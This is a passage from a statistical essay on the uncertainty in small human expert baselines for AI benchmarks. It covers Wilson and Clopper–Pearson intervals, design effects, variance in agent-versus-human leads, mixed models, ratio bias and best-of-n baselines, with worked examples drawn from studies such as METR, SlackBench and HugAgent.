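Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples and corrects them by cutting off less than 2.5% at each end. With three people the correction changes nothing, because the interval already runs from the lowest score to the highest and no resample can have a mean outside that range.

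### Tasks that people pass or fail

Many research tasks have no partial credit. If three experts attempt such a task and all pass, s is zero and the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, since every resample consists of three passes. Neither method allows for the possibility that a fourth expert would fail.

Three other intervals avoid this. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, includes every pass rate at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one has a probability of 2.5% or more. When three out of three independent experts pass, the interval runs from 29% to 100%. The lower limit is 29% because three experts all pass with probability p³ if the population's pass rate is p, and p³ is about 0.025 when p is 0.29.

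The Wilson interval contains every pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The standard error is calculated from each candidate rate rather than from the observed one, so the interval's width is never zero. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which pass rates are plausible before anyone takes the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, three passes out of three give a 95% interval from 40% to 99%.

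| Result | Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 pass | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% | 9% to 99% | 19% to 93% |
| 3 of 3 pass | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 40% to 99% |
| 5 of 5 pass | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 54% to 100% |

(These are calculations from the standard formulas.)

After three passes out of three, all three of these methods still allow that most of the expert population would fail.

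Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on small evaluations of AI models in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96 interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 pass-or-fail results), for a total of 80,000, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With few results, the 1.96 interval and the bootstrap fell well short of their stated confidence, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it. The Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary because it guarantees that coverage never falls below the stated level. Their data points represent a model's answers to questions, but the arithmetic is the same for experts who each attempt one task once.

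The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew the true rates from the interval's own uniform prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as data accumulated. They recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Clopper–Pearson is still the safer choice for a benchmark that needs guaranteed coverage on every task.

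They advise against using the t interval, which is meant for scores with partial credit, on pass-or-fail results. In their comparison of two models with three results each, the interval was more than 100 percentage points wide.

### One expert

A single score contains no information about the spread, so any useful interval has to bring in the spread from somewhere else.

Suppose one expert scores 60, and earlier studies suggest that such experts' scores on such tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval is then 60 plus or minus 1.96 × 15, or from 31 to 89. With a standard deviation of 10 points it runs from 40 to 80, and with 20 points from 21 to 99. Reporting the interval for both a low and a high value shows readers how much it depends on the assumed standard deviation. For working times, METR's standard deviation is 0.78 on the log scale, so the interval is found by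 dividing and multiplying by e to the power 1.96 × 0.78, or 4.6. One attempt of 5 hours then gives an interval from 1.1 to 23 hours for the typical time. This interval may be too narrow, since METR's figure comes from successful attempts only.

A spread borrowed from another study is reliable only to the extent that the two studies have similar people, kinds of task, time limits and tools. The single expert also has to be an ordinary draw from the population. If the evaluator picked the strongest person available, or published the score because it was good, the interval is centred on the wrong value. For the pair of researchers in Anthropic's study, the evaluator would have to borrow the spread among such pairs, not among individuals.

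Averaging three attempts at equivalent tasks by one expert reduces the error from luck but not the error from the choice of expert. With the earlier example's between-expert spread of 12 and within-expert spread of 9, the standard error is √(144 + 81/3), or 13.1 points, compared with 8.7 for three experts making one attempt each. An evaluator who treats the one expert's three attempts as if they came from three experts will calculate a standard error of about 5.2 (9/√3), which is too low because the spread of those attempts doesn't include differences between experts.

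### Borrowing the spread from other tasks

Most benchmarks have several tasks, and the evaluator can use all of them to estimate one common spread. The method is to take the squared distance of each score from the mean of its own task, add these up over all tasks, and divide by the total degrees of freedom. Ten tasks with three people each have 20 degrees of freedom instead of two. The t multiplier falls from 4.3 to 2.1, and the half-width for each task's mean falls from 2.5 s to 1.2 times the pooled s. That is about what five people per task would have achieved without pooling. Four tasks with three people each, the number of attempts that PaperBench planned, would give a half-width of 1.3 times the pooled s, provided that everyone finished. (These are calculations from the t distribution, for different people on each task.)

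Pooling assumes that experts vary equally on every task. If they don't, the interval is too narrow for a task where one clever idea separates the best from the rest, and too wide for a routine one. Comparing s across tasks is a weak check of this assumption with three people per task, because s can range from 0.16 to 1.9 times the true spread by chance alone. The assumption is more plausible for working times on a log scale, where it means that people differ by similar ratios on short and long tasks.

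The estimate of spread can also come from another study. For the three attempts of 2, 4 and 16 hours, we can replace the poorly estimated log standard deviation of 1.06 with METR's 0.78 and reduce the multiplier from 4.30 to 1.96. The interval for the geometric mean then narrows from 0.4–70 hours to 2.1–12 hours. Most of this narrowing comes from the incorrect assumption that 0.78 is certain and applicable here.

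A less drastic approach gives the outside figure limited weight. Suppose an evaluator has data from the nine invented baseliners, with a spread of 15 and eight degrees of freedom, and three new people score 40, 50 and 70. A weighted average of the two variances, (8 × 225 + 2 × 233)/10, gives a spread of 15.1 with ten degrees of freedom. The interval for the new group's population mean is then 34 to 73, instead of the 15 to 91 calculated from the three scores alone. In Bayesian terms, the earlier study's spread serves as a prior. An evaluator who trusts it less can count it as four degrees of freedom instead of eight.

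Hierarchical models extend this idea by letting the spread differ from task to task. They assume that the spreads come from a common distribution, which is estimated from all the data. A task with only two or three scores then gets an estimated spread close to the common value, while the estimate for a task with many scores depends mostly on its own scores.

Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical model for pass-or-fail questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text. The model also applies to experts who each attempt several tasks, with one group per expert. It has an overall success rate, a separate rate for each group, and a parameter that controls how close the group rates are to the overall rate. To fit the model, a computer draws 10,000 candidate pairs of overall rate and closeness from the priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed results,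 and redraws from the pairs using these weights. The interval is the middle 95% of the redrawn overall rates. In their simulations, which went down to two groups of five questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size.

As before, the simulated data came from the same model and priors. With two or three experts, the result depends heavily on the prior for how similar experts are, because so few people cannot show this. A prior on the average adds another risk, because an evaluator who expects experts to score about 40% and builds that into the model will get a baseline closer to 40%, and may have a stake in that result. Using prior information only for the spread avoids this, since the average still comes entirely from the people tested.

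### Experts who resemble one another

All these intervals assume that the experts are independent. Three engineers from the same laboratory may have learned the same methods and may share the same blind spots. Write ρ for the correlation between two such people's scores, which is the share of the variance they have in common. The variance of their sum then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

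σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of n experts whose scores have pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of a smaller number of independent experts, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), called the effective number of experts. The divisor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the "design effect", which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It can be large. When Miller accounted for a reading test having many questions about each passage, the standard error of a model's score tripled.

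If three colleagues' scores have a correlation of 0.5, their mean is only as precise as the mean of 1.5 independent experts. The scores also understate the spread among experts, because whatever the colleagues share shifts all three scores together without changing the differences between them. As a result, the 95% t interval contains the population mean only 84% of the time. (The correlation doubles the variance of the mean and halves the average value of s², so the usual t ratio is twice as large as it should be. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% cutoff is 4.30, and a correct t ratio stays within half of that, ±2.15, in 84% of samples.) The evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from the three scores, and has to either judge it from how the people were recruited or test people from several laboratories.

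The fifteen experts who predicted the winners of web-page tests in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* had a correlation of 0.54, so the formula gives 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54), or the 1.8 independent judgments mentioned earlier. More experts would hardly have helped, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.85 here.

As before, the 1.8 applies to pooling the experts' votes on a test, not to the sampling of people. But the correlation also limits what the study can show about other web-page tests. The experts gave 740 answers about 50 tests, but because they tended to be right or wrong together, those answers are worth about 88 independent ones. Their accuracy of 48.5% therefore has a margin of about ten points either way. (This is a calculation from the same formula, with 14.8 answers per test.)

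### Three researchers on SlackBench

*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 140 questions about the messages, code and documents of a simulated research group. Three researchers who had not helped build the benchmark answered the questions using AI tools and averaged 84.5%, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 77.0% to 92.0%.

Li and colleagues do not say whether they resampled people or questions, how they divided the questions among the three people, or what each person scored. This can be partly reconstructed from the numbers.

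If the interval came from resampling the three researchers, its ends are their lowest and highest scores, 77.0 and 92.0. An average of 84.5 would then put the third researcher at 84.5 too, exactly halfway between the other two, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

The overall score is the unweighted average of four category scores. If the uncertainty interval comes from resampling questions, its width depends on the number of questions in each category.

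| Category | Questions | Human score | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 58 | 91% | 3.8 points |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | 48 | 90% | 4.3 points |
| Summarising | 14 | 82% | at most 10.3 points |
| Inferring people's circumstances | 20 | 75% | 9.7 points |

(The standard errors are calculations from the published scores, assuming one human result per question. Summaries earn partial credit, so their standard error is probably smaller than the maximum.)

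Squaring these four figures, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by four gives a standard error of at most 3.8 points for the overall score. The 95% margin is then between 5.5 points, if the summaries contribute nothing, and 7.5 points, which is the published margin. Redrawing questions would therefore produce an interval of about the right width and a nearly symmetric shape without any coincidence. That makes it the likelier explanation, but it isn't certain because the calculation depends on how the researchers divided the questions.

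An interval from redrawn questions describes how these three researchers would do on other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't account for how other researchers might score. If we assume that researchers' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error from people is 10/√3, or 5.8 points. Combining this with the 3.8 points from the questions gives a total standard error of 6.9 points and an interval from about 71% to 98%. If Li and colleagues did redraw people, s is 7.5 points and the t interval runs from 66% to the maximum of 100%.

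Having 140 questions doesn't make up for having only three people. Anglin sets the degrees of freedom at the number of people minus one, however many items each person contributes. Anglin also tested several intervals in simulations with 5 to 50 people. With fewer than 20 people and about 30 items per person, a bootstrap interval that resampled whole people contained the true value less than 90% of the time. An interval that adjusted both the sample size and the degrees of freedom did much better. Calculating one for SlackBench requires the three researchers' individual scores. The best agent's score of 80.25% lies inside all the intervals above, including the narrow one Li and colleagues published.

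## Adding human uncertainty to the difference between agent and expert

An agent's lead is its average score minus the experts' average score, so any error in the experts' average changes the lead by the same amount. The agent's average also has error, because agents' scores vary from run to run, so an uncertainty interval for the lead has to account for both.

### The lead on one task

Suppose an agent makes m runs at a task and n experts make one attempt each. Write a for the error in the agent's average and h for the error in the human average. The error in the lead is a − h, and its square is a² − 2ah + h². If the runs and the experts are independent, the middle term averages zero over many repetitions of the study, which leaves the two variances:

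variance of the lead = s_A²/m + s_H²/n

Here s_A is the standard deviation of the agent's runs and s_H is the standard deviation of the experts' scores. The variances add even though the evaluator subtracts the averages, because lucky runs by the agent and an unlucky group of experts both make the agent's lead too large. Miller gives the same rule for comparing two AI models.

In an invented example, six agent runs average 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and three experts score 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The experts average 1.00, also with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the agent leads by 0.50.

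An evaluator who treats the human average as exact uses only the agent's standard error, which is 0.30/√6, or 0.12. With the t multiplier of 2.57 for six runs, the 95% interval for the lead is 0.19 to 0.81. This interval is correct only for judging whether the agent's long-run average exceeds the average of these three human attempts.

For a claim about the expert population, the variance is 0.09/6 + 0.09/3 = 0.045, and the standard error is 0.21. Two thirds of the variance comes from the experts. Welch's method is the usual t interval for two groups with different spreads. To get the degrees of freedom, square each group's part of the variance, divide it by that group's degrees of freedom, and add the two results. The squared total variance divided by this sum is 0.045²/(0.015²/5 + 0.030²/2), or 4.1, which gives a multiplier of 2.75. The interval is −0.08 to 1.08, so the average expert might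 be as good as the agent.

Agent runs are cheap, and it is tempting to narrow the interval by adding more of them.

| Agent runs | Experts | Standard error of the lead | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.21 | 4.1 | −0.08 to 1.08 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.17 | 2.0 | −0.24 to 1.24 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.11 to 0.89 |

(These are calculations by Welch's method, assuming that the extra runs and experts leave the means and standard deviations unchanged.)

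The interval is wider with 600 runs than with six, even though the standard error is slightly smaller. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the experts, whose spread the evaluator has estimated from three scores, and the multiplier rises to about 4.3 to allow for that. Even if the evaluator knew that the experts' true spread was 0.30, having only three of them would leave a margin of at least 0.34 either way (1.96 × 0.30/√3). Adding three experts would narrow the interval, which adding 594 runs fails to do.

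### What redrawing tasks already covers

Most benchmarks report an average lead over many tasks. On each task,

observed lead = true lead + task effect + agent noise − human noise

The true lead is the agent's average lead over all tasks of this kind, and the task effect is how far its lead on this task is above or below that average. Agent noise and human noise are the errors a and h from before.

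Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, scored out of 100, and the task effect has a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent makes four runs at each task, with a standard deviation of 10. Three experts attempt each task, different people every time, with a standard deviation of 15. The variances are 100 for the task effect, 25 for agent noise (10²/4) and 75 for human noise (15²/3). Observed leads therefore vary from task to task with a variance of 200, and their average has a standard error of √(200/20), or 3.2 points. (This example and its variations below are invented.)

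An evaluator can account for human sampling error without estimating it separately. The standard deviation of the 20 observed leads already includes this error, because the particular experts sampled for each task raised or lowered that task's lead. A bootstrap that redraws whole tasks, keeping each task's human score attached, includes it for the same reason. Miller makes the equivalent point about AI models: the spread of scores across questions already includes the randomness in each answer. So keeping the human scores fixed while redrawing tasks, as Jaffe and Sherburn do for TasteVal, is not an error in itself.

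Adding the human noise again would count it twice, raising the variance to 275 and the standard error to 3.7 points, which is 17% too large. Similarly, a bootstrap that redraws tasks and then redraws the runs within each task counts most of the agent noise twice.

All this holds only if no expert works on more than one task and the tasks can be treated as a random sample of the tasks the claim covers.

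### Where redrawing tasks fails

Experts are hard to find, so evaluators often ask the same people to attempt several tasks. Suppose the same three experts attempt all 20. Their variance of 225 consists of 81 for general skill and 144 for luck and how well each person suits each task. If the three are unusually skilled, they raise the human score on every task by the same amount. This changes the average lead but not the differences between tasks, so a bootstrap that resamples only tasks does not account for it. The bootstrap gives a variance of (100 + 25 + 144/3)/20 = 8.65 and a standard error of 2.9 points. The correct variance also includes 81/3 = 27 for the experts' general skill, which raises the standard error to 6.0 points. With 200 tasks instead of 20, the bootstrap would give a standard error of 0.9 points when the correct one is 5.3.

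Real designs often lie between these cases. For instance, PaperBench planned twelve attempts by eight people, so only some of the human error carried over from one paper to another.

Redrawing tasks gives too wide an interval when the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, because task effects are then part of the quantity being estimated rather than a source of error. With different experts on each task, the variance is (25 + 75)/20 = 5, and the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 3.2. The evaluator has to calculate this standard error from the spreads within tasks and include the human variance. Redrawing only the agent's runs would omit it and give 1.1 points.

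Averaging across tasks does not reduce the uncertainty in a claim about a single task, so the evaluator still needs the formula for one task. Recruitment bias is even worse, because it shifts the lead on every task in the same direction and resampling cannot detect it.

| Situation | Correct standard error | Standard error from redrawing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different experts on each task, claim about all such tasks | 3.2 | 3.2 |
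| Same three experts on all 20 tasks | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Different experts, claim about these 20 tasks only | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Claim about one of the tasks | 10 | none |
| Different experts, all from a pool 5 points below the profession | 3.2, plus a bias of 5 points | 3.2 |

### Treating both people and tasks as samples

Psychologists have dealt with repeated use of the same people and materials for decades. In a typical language experiment, every participant responds to the same list of words. Researchers wanted to generalise to other people and other words, but their statistics accounted only for the sampling of people. Herbert Clark criticised this in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). A factor is "fixed" if its members are the only ones of interest, and "random" if they are a sample from a larger population. Two factors are "crossed" when every member of one is paired with every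 member of the other, as when every person responds to every word.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) describes Clark's remedy, a statistic called min-F′. An F ratio is the squared effect divided by its squared standard error. Researchers calculate F₁ from the differences between people and F₂ from the differences between items, then combine them as min-F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂), which amounts to adding the two squared standard errors.

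The same sum works for an agent benchmark. In the example with three experts on all 20 tasks, the evaluator averages each expert's scores over the tasks. The spread of those three averages gives a squared standard error of about 29.4 (27 + 144/60), and the spread of leads between tasks gives 8.65. The square root of their sum, 38.05, is 6.2 points, close to the correct 6.0. The estimate is slightly too large because both calculations include luck and fit. The multiplier must also allow for having only three experts.

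Psychologists later required only that each test be significant separately. Barr and colleagues show that this produces too many false positives when effects vary across both people and items. For example, with about twenty people or items, the usual threshold for each test is about 4.4. If F₁ and F₂ are both 6, each exceeds that threshold, but min-F′ is only 3.

Mixed models now do the whole calculation in one step by estimating a separate variance for each source of error. Judd, Westfall and Kenny described the method for studies that sample both people and stimuli in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), and showed that ignoring either factor causes substantial bias. Their review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), suggests that many failed replications in psychology probably stem from this mistake.

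The review also helps to explain why error from human skill is so hard to remove from agent comparisons. Participants' general ability cancels out of the difference between two experimental conditions only when the same participants take part in both. The agent and the experts attempt the same tasks, so task difficulty cancels. But an expert cannot also take part as the agent, so the expert's skill stays in the difference.

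Such a model can let some tasks be harder than others but still treat the agent's lead as the same on all of them. Barr and colleagues warn that models with this kind of omission can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. A model for an agent benchmark should therefore let the lead vary by task too.

### Readers and cases in radiology

In radiology, researchers compare diagnostic tools by having several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same set of patients' images, called cases. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends such a multi-reader multi-case study for new technology and wants many readers, since their abilities vary. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a common analysis that models a reader's accuracy with a given tool as the sum of an overall average, effects for the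 tool, the reader and the combination of the two, and an error. The errors are correlated because all the readers interpret the same cases.

Many of these studies compare clinicians with and without a tool. The protocol *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, for a trial of AI that detects fractures, plans this comparison and treats both readers and images as random. Comparing readers with and without the tool largely cancels out each reader's general skill, which does not happen when a study compares an AI system with the readers.

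One example of the latter is *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, which tested an AI model for spotting a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The model's specificity, the share of healthy children it correctly cleared, was 81.7%, compared with 77.1% for three radiologists together. The study reports this difference as highly significant (P < 0.001). But two of the radiologists scored higher than the model, at 87.2% and 89%, while the third scored 55%.

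If the three are a sample of radiologists, the standard error of their average is 11 points, and the interval for the model's lead of 4.6 points runs from about −43 to 52. The study's finding on sensitivity, the share of sick children detected, is much more robust. Even with AI assistance, the radiologists detected 51%, 40.8% and 51%, against 81.7% for the model alone, and the interval for that lead is about 19 to 49 points. (Both are t intervals calculated from the three readers' scores. They ignore the error from the choice of cases, so they are if anything too narrow.)

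Differences often stop being statistically significant when observers are treated as random rather than fixed. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* analysed five observers' ratings both ways. With observers as random, the intervals widened and some significant differences disappeared. The main analysis kept the observers fixed, following advice to do so when observers are few or unrepresentative. That is defensible if the conclusion is about those five people. But treating them as fixed doesn't make their ratings more informative about radiologists in general, and someone who sees only the narrower interval may well assume that it covers that wider group.

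Small numbers of readers are common even in multi-reader multi-case studies. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (2014) reviewed 51 such studies. The median number of readers was six, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

### Redrawing people in HugAgent

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a recent AI benchmark, shows how much scores can depend on which people are sampled. It tests whether models can predict a particular person's opinions on healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and how new information would change them. It uses 1,742 items from 54 people. To measure the uncertainty, Li, Mo and colleagues resampled the 54 participants 1,000 times, keeping each person's items together, and recalculated every score.

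The top-ranked model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, had an overall index of 69.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across five runs. Resampling the people gave a much wider interval, from 50.7 to 80.5. Anyone who looked only at the variation between runs would have thought the index was accurate to within a point.

The participants in HugAgent are the people whose opinions the models try to predict, so they serve as tasks rather than as competitors. The human baseline measures how consistently 13 participants answered when asked again two weeks later. They scored 85.7% (interval 80.9% to 90.4%) on predicting changes of opinion, while no model's interval extended above 72.7%. The human and model intervals overlapped on inferring current opinions, and the researchers claimed no clear separation there.

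### Dividing by the human score

Some benchmarks report the agent's score as a multiple of the human score, much as ResearchGym reports it as a multiple of a published method's score. Noise in the denominator inflates the average ratio.

Suppose the average expert would score 50 on every task, but each task has a single baseliner, who scores either 35 or 65 with equal probability. An agent that always scores 50 is as good as the average expert. On half the tasks, the ratio of the agent's score to the baseliner's is 50/35, or 1.43, and on the other half it is 50/65, or 0.77. The average ratio is 1.10, so the agent appears to lead by 10%. Adding more tasks doesn't correct this error and only narrows the confidence interval around 1.10.

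The inflation is roughly (σ/μ)²/n, where μ is the experts' true average, σ their spread and n the number of experts per task. With a spread of 15 and an average of 50, this gives about 9% for one expert and 3% for three. The problem is much larger for working times. If two equally fast people draw their times from METR's distribution, with its log standard deviation of 0.78, the average of the first person's time divided by the second's is 1.84. Dividing the other way round also gives 1.84, so each appears to be far slower than the other. (The figure is e to the power 0.78².)

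A simple remedy is to add up the agent's scores and the human scores separately, then divide once. If each task has different experts, their errors mostly cancel before the division. Using the geometric mean of the ratios also removes the paradox for working times. In the example with scores of 35 and 65, it gives 1.05 rather than exactly 1 because it compares the agent with the experts' geometric mean of 47.7. When the denominator is a published result, selection for good results probably pushes the ratio in the opposite direction.

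HugAgent's index is also a ratio, with random guessing at 0 and the human score at 100. On inferring current opinions, random guessing gets 51.9% right, LLaMA 3.3 70B gets 76.4%, and the participants agreed with their own earlier answers 84.8% of the time. For this component alone, the model has therefore covered 74% of the distance from guessing to the human score. That figure would be 87% if the human score were at the lower end of its interval (80.0%) and 65% if it were at the upper end (89.7%). Setting the human score to 100 by definition hides this uncertainty.

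### One baseline for many models

Evaluators usually compare every model with the same human score. If that score is five points too low, every model's lead over humans is five points too large. The gap between two models doesn't change, because the human score drops out when one lead is subtracted from the other. The error therefore shifts the point at which models appear to overtake humans without changing how the models rank.

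Sampling error in the human baseline can matter a good deal for forecasts. With three experts whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their mean is 8.7 points. If the best model's score rises by two points a month, an error of that size moves the forecast date of overtaking by more than four months.

A shared baseline also means that several models beating it is weaker evidence than it seems. With the earlier variances of 25 for agent noise and 75 for human noise on one task, the errors in two models' leads have a correlation of 0.75. If the three experts scored below their usual level, every model's lead will be inflated by the same amount.

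*CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on ten behavioural experiments from psychology, has a shared error of this kind that resampling would not reveal. Its human baselines come mostly from published studies, not from people who completed its versions of the tasks. In the visual recognition task, its images are probably easier to recognise than the photographs in the original study. People would probably beat the published score, so every agent's result on that task looks better than it should. *CogArena* acknowledges this and plans to collect new human data.

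Rankings are less reliable when the benchmark averages the ratio of model score to human score over tasks. Suppose one model scores 60 and 40 on two tasks and another scores 45 and 54. If the human score is 50 on both tasks, the first model has the higher average ratio, 1.00 against 0.99. If the human scores are instead 65 and 35, the second model has the higher average, 1.12 against 1.03, because a low human score gives its task more weight.

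### The moving crossing point in METR's data

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, shows how far a crossing point can move. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the reanalysis compares these with a curve for METR's human baseliners. Each curve has the form

log odds of success = α + β × log₂(task length in minutes)

The intercept α describes performance on very short tasks, and the slope β, which is negative, describes how quickly success falls with length. The model is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than the crossing point, the length at which the two curves meet, and less reliable on longer ones. The base-2 logarithm of the crossing point is the difference between the intercepts divided by the difference between the slopes.

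For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. It was so distant because the curves were nearly parallel, with a slope of −0.40 for the model and −0.38 for the baseliners. The reanalysis warns against reading much into the figure.

Because the baseliners had poor incentives, the reanalysis also included a stronger hypothetical group, with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% on the fitted human curve. With this group, the crossing point fell to 35.9 minutes.

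| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Crossing point, Claude Opus 4.5 | Crossing point, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Lead of Claude Opus 4.5 on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (fitted) | 444 billion minutes | 440 minutes | about +11 points |
| 50% (assumed) | 35.9 minutes | 39.4 minutes | about −17 points |

(The last column is a calculation. It uses the model's slope and its 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which together imply a success rate of about 33% at 16 hours.)

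The arithmetic is correct. Keeping the human intercept at 2.55 and requiring 50% success at 960 minutes gives a human slope of −0.26, and the curves then cross at about 33 minutes, which agrees with 35.9 apart from rounding. But the 50% is assumed, not measured, and the result also depends on how the humans improve. The reanalysis changed only the slope, so its stronger humans are no better at one-minute tasks and gain more as tasks get longer. If better incentives instead raised the log odds of success equally at all lengths, the same 50% at 16 hours would put the humans ahead on every task of a minute or more, and the curves would not cross in that range. Better-motivated people might also finish faster, which would change the task lengths that all the curves depend on, but the reanalysis keeps those lengths fixed.

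Much smaller errors would have been enough to move the original figure. If the baseliners' true success rate on 16-hour tasks were 27% instead of 22%, with the same intercept, the crossing point would fall from 840,000 years to about three months. Even with 50 independent attempts at such tasks, a success rate of 22% has a standard error of 5.9 points. (Both figures are calculations from the fitted curves and the standard formula. The three months is sensitive to the rounding of the model's published slope.)

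The two models also change places in the table, although they share a human baseline. Their curves cross at around 45 minutes, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max slightly more reliable on shorter tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer ones. Which model has the higher crossing point with the human curve therefore depends on where that curve meets theirs. At any fixed task length, the comparison between the two models doesn't depend on the human baseline.

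The projected date at which AI models would exceed human reliability at every task length was less sensitive to the human baseline. It moved from September 2026 with the fitted human curve to December 2026 with an assumed 50% success rate at 16 hours, and to April 2027 with 80%. Those dates come from a trend fitted before the Claude Opus 4.5 result, which was ahead of the trend. A lead in success rate at a stated task length is easier to interpret than the dates or the crossing points because it requires no extrapolation beyond the tasks that people attempted. On 16-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 has a success rate of about 33%, which is 11 points above the fitted human baseline but 17 points below the assumed 50% baseline.

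## Using the best of a few experts as the standard

The better-motivated baseliners in that reanalysis were hypothetical. Other evaluators guard against weak or unmotivated baseliners by having several people attempt each task and counting only the best attempt.

An expert who gives up lowers the best score much less than the mean. Suppose three experts are drawn from the invented population with a mean of 50 and a spread of 15, and one of them, chosen at random, quits and scores zero. The expected mean of the three falls from 50 to 33. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score falls only from 62.7 to 58.5, the average for the best of two experts. Taking the best also suits research, where a team that tries three approaches keeps the one that worked.

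The "expert" score in PaperBench may be lower than the best that three people would have reached in 48 hours, because only the person leading after one week continued. Starace and colleagues noticed that human scores rise slowly in the first hours, so someone who began by reading carefully might have overtaken the leader later.

### Why more experts mean a higher standard

The best of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap is 1.13 standard deviations, so the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the population's mean. For larger groups, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a table of the expected best score in standard deviations above the mean, computed by numerical integration. Multiplying a value from the table by a real test's standard deviation and adding the test's mean gives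 the expected best score on that test.

| Experts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best, for a mean of 50 and a spread of 15 | Average percentile of the best | Chance that the best exceeds the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50th | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 58.5 | 67th | 19% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 62.7 | 75th | 27% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 65.4 | 80th | 34% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 67.4 | 83rd | 41% |
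| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 | 91st | 65% |

(The last three columns are calculations.)

An agent that always scores 60 beats the expected best score of two experts but not that of three. Its chance of beating the actual best score is 56% against two experts, 42% against three and 5% against ten, and only the number of experts sampled differs between these cases.

The percentiles don't depend on the bell curve. If a fourth expert joins a group of three, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the newcomer beats the best of the original three a quarter of the time. On average, then, a quarter of the population would outscore the best of three, which puts that score at the 75th percentile. (The expected score of 62.7 lies at the 80th percentile, because an unusually high score pulls up the average score more than the average percentile.)

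The percentile of the best person in a small group varies widely around its average. The best of n people exceeds a given percentile unless all n fall below it, so the probability that the best of three randomly chosen experts is above the 90th percentile is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In 95% of groups of three, the best person is between the 29th and 99th percentiles, so the standard could be set by a below-average expert or by one of the best in the field.

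Nuclear engineers use the same calculation, called Wilks' formula, when they take the highest of a few measurements as a safe upper limit. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) applies it to samples from contaminated sites. It takes 59 measurements to be 95% confident that the highest exceeds the 95th percentile. An evaluator who wanted the same confidence that the best baseliner was in the top 5% of a profession would need 59 experts per task, or 29 for the top 10%.

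Research tasks can make the standard even more erratic. Suppose one expert in ten spots a method that makes a task easy. A group of three experts then has a 27% chance of including such a person, who would raise the human baseline from ordinary to very high. On a benchmark with eight such tasks, this would happen on about two, and a reader who saw only the best scores might conclude that those two tasks were easier.

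### The best score is a noisy one

With three experts, the best score varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 0.75σ, compared with 0.58σ for the mean. In the invented population, these are 11.2 and 8.7 points. An evaluator with a good estimate of the spread from other tasks can therefore estimate the expected best of three more precisely by adding 0.85σ to the mean. But the mean is sensitive to people who give up, and the best score was used to avoid that sensitivity.

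The best attempt also tends to benefit from luck. With the earlier between-expert spread of 12 points and within-expert spread of 9, the best of three attempts averages 12.7 points above the mean, for a score of about 63. Skill and fit with the task account for 64% of that lead, or 8.1 points, so the same person would be expected to score about 58 on an equivalent task. An agent that scores just below the best attempt could therefore still be better than the person who made it.

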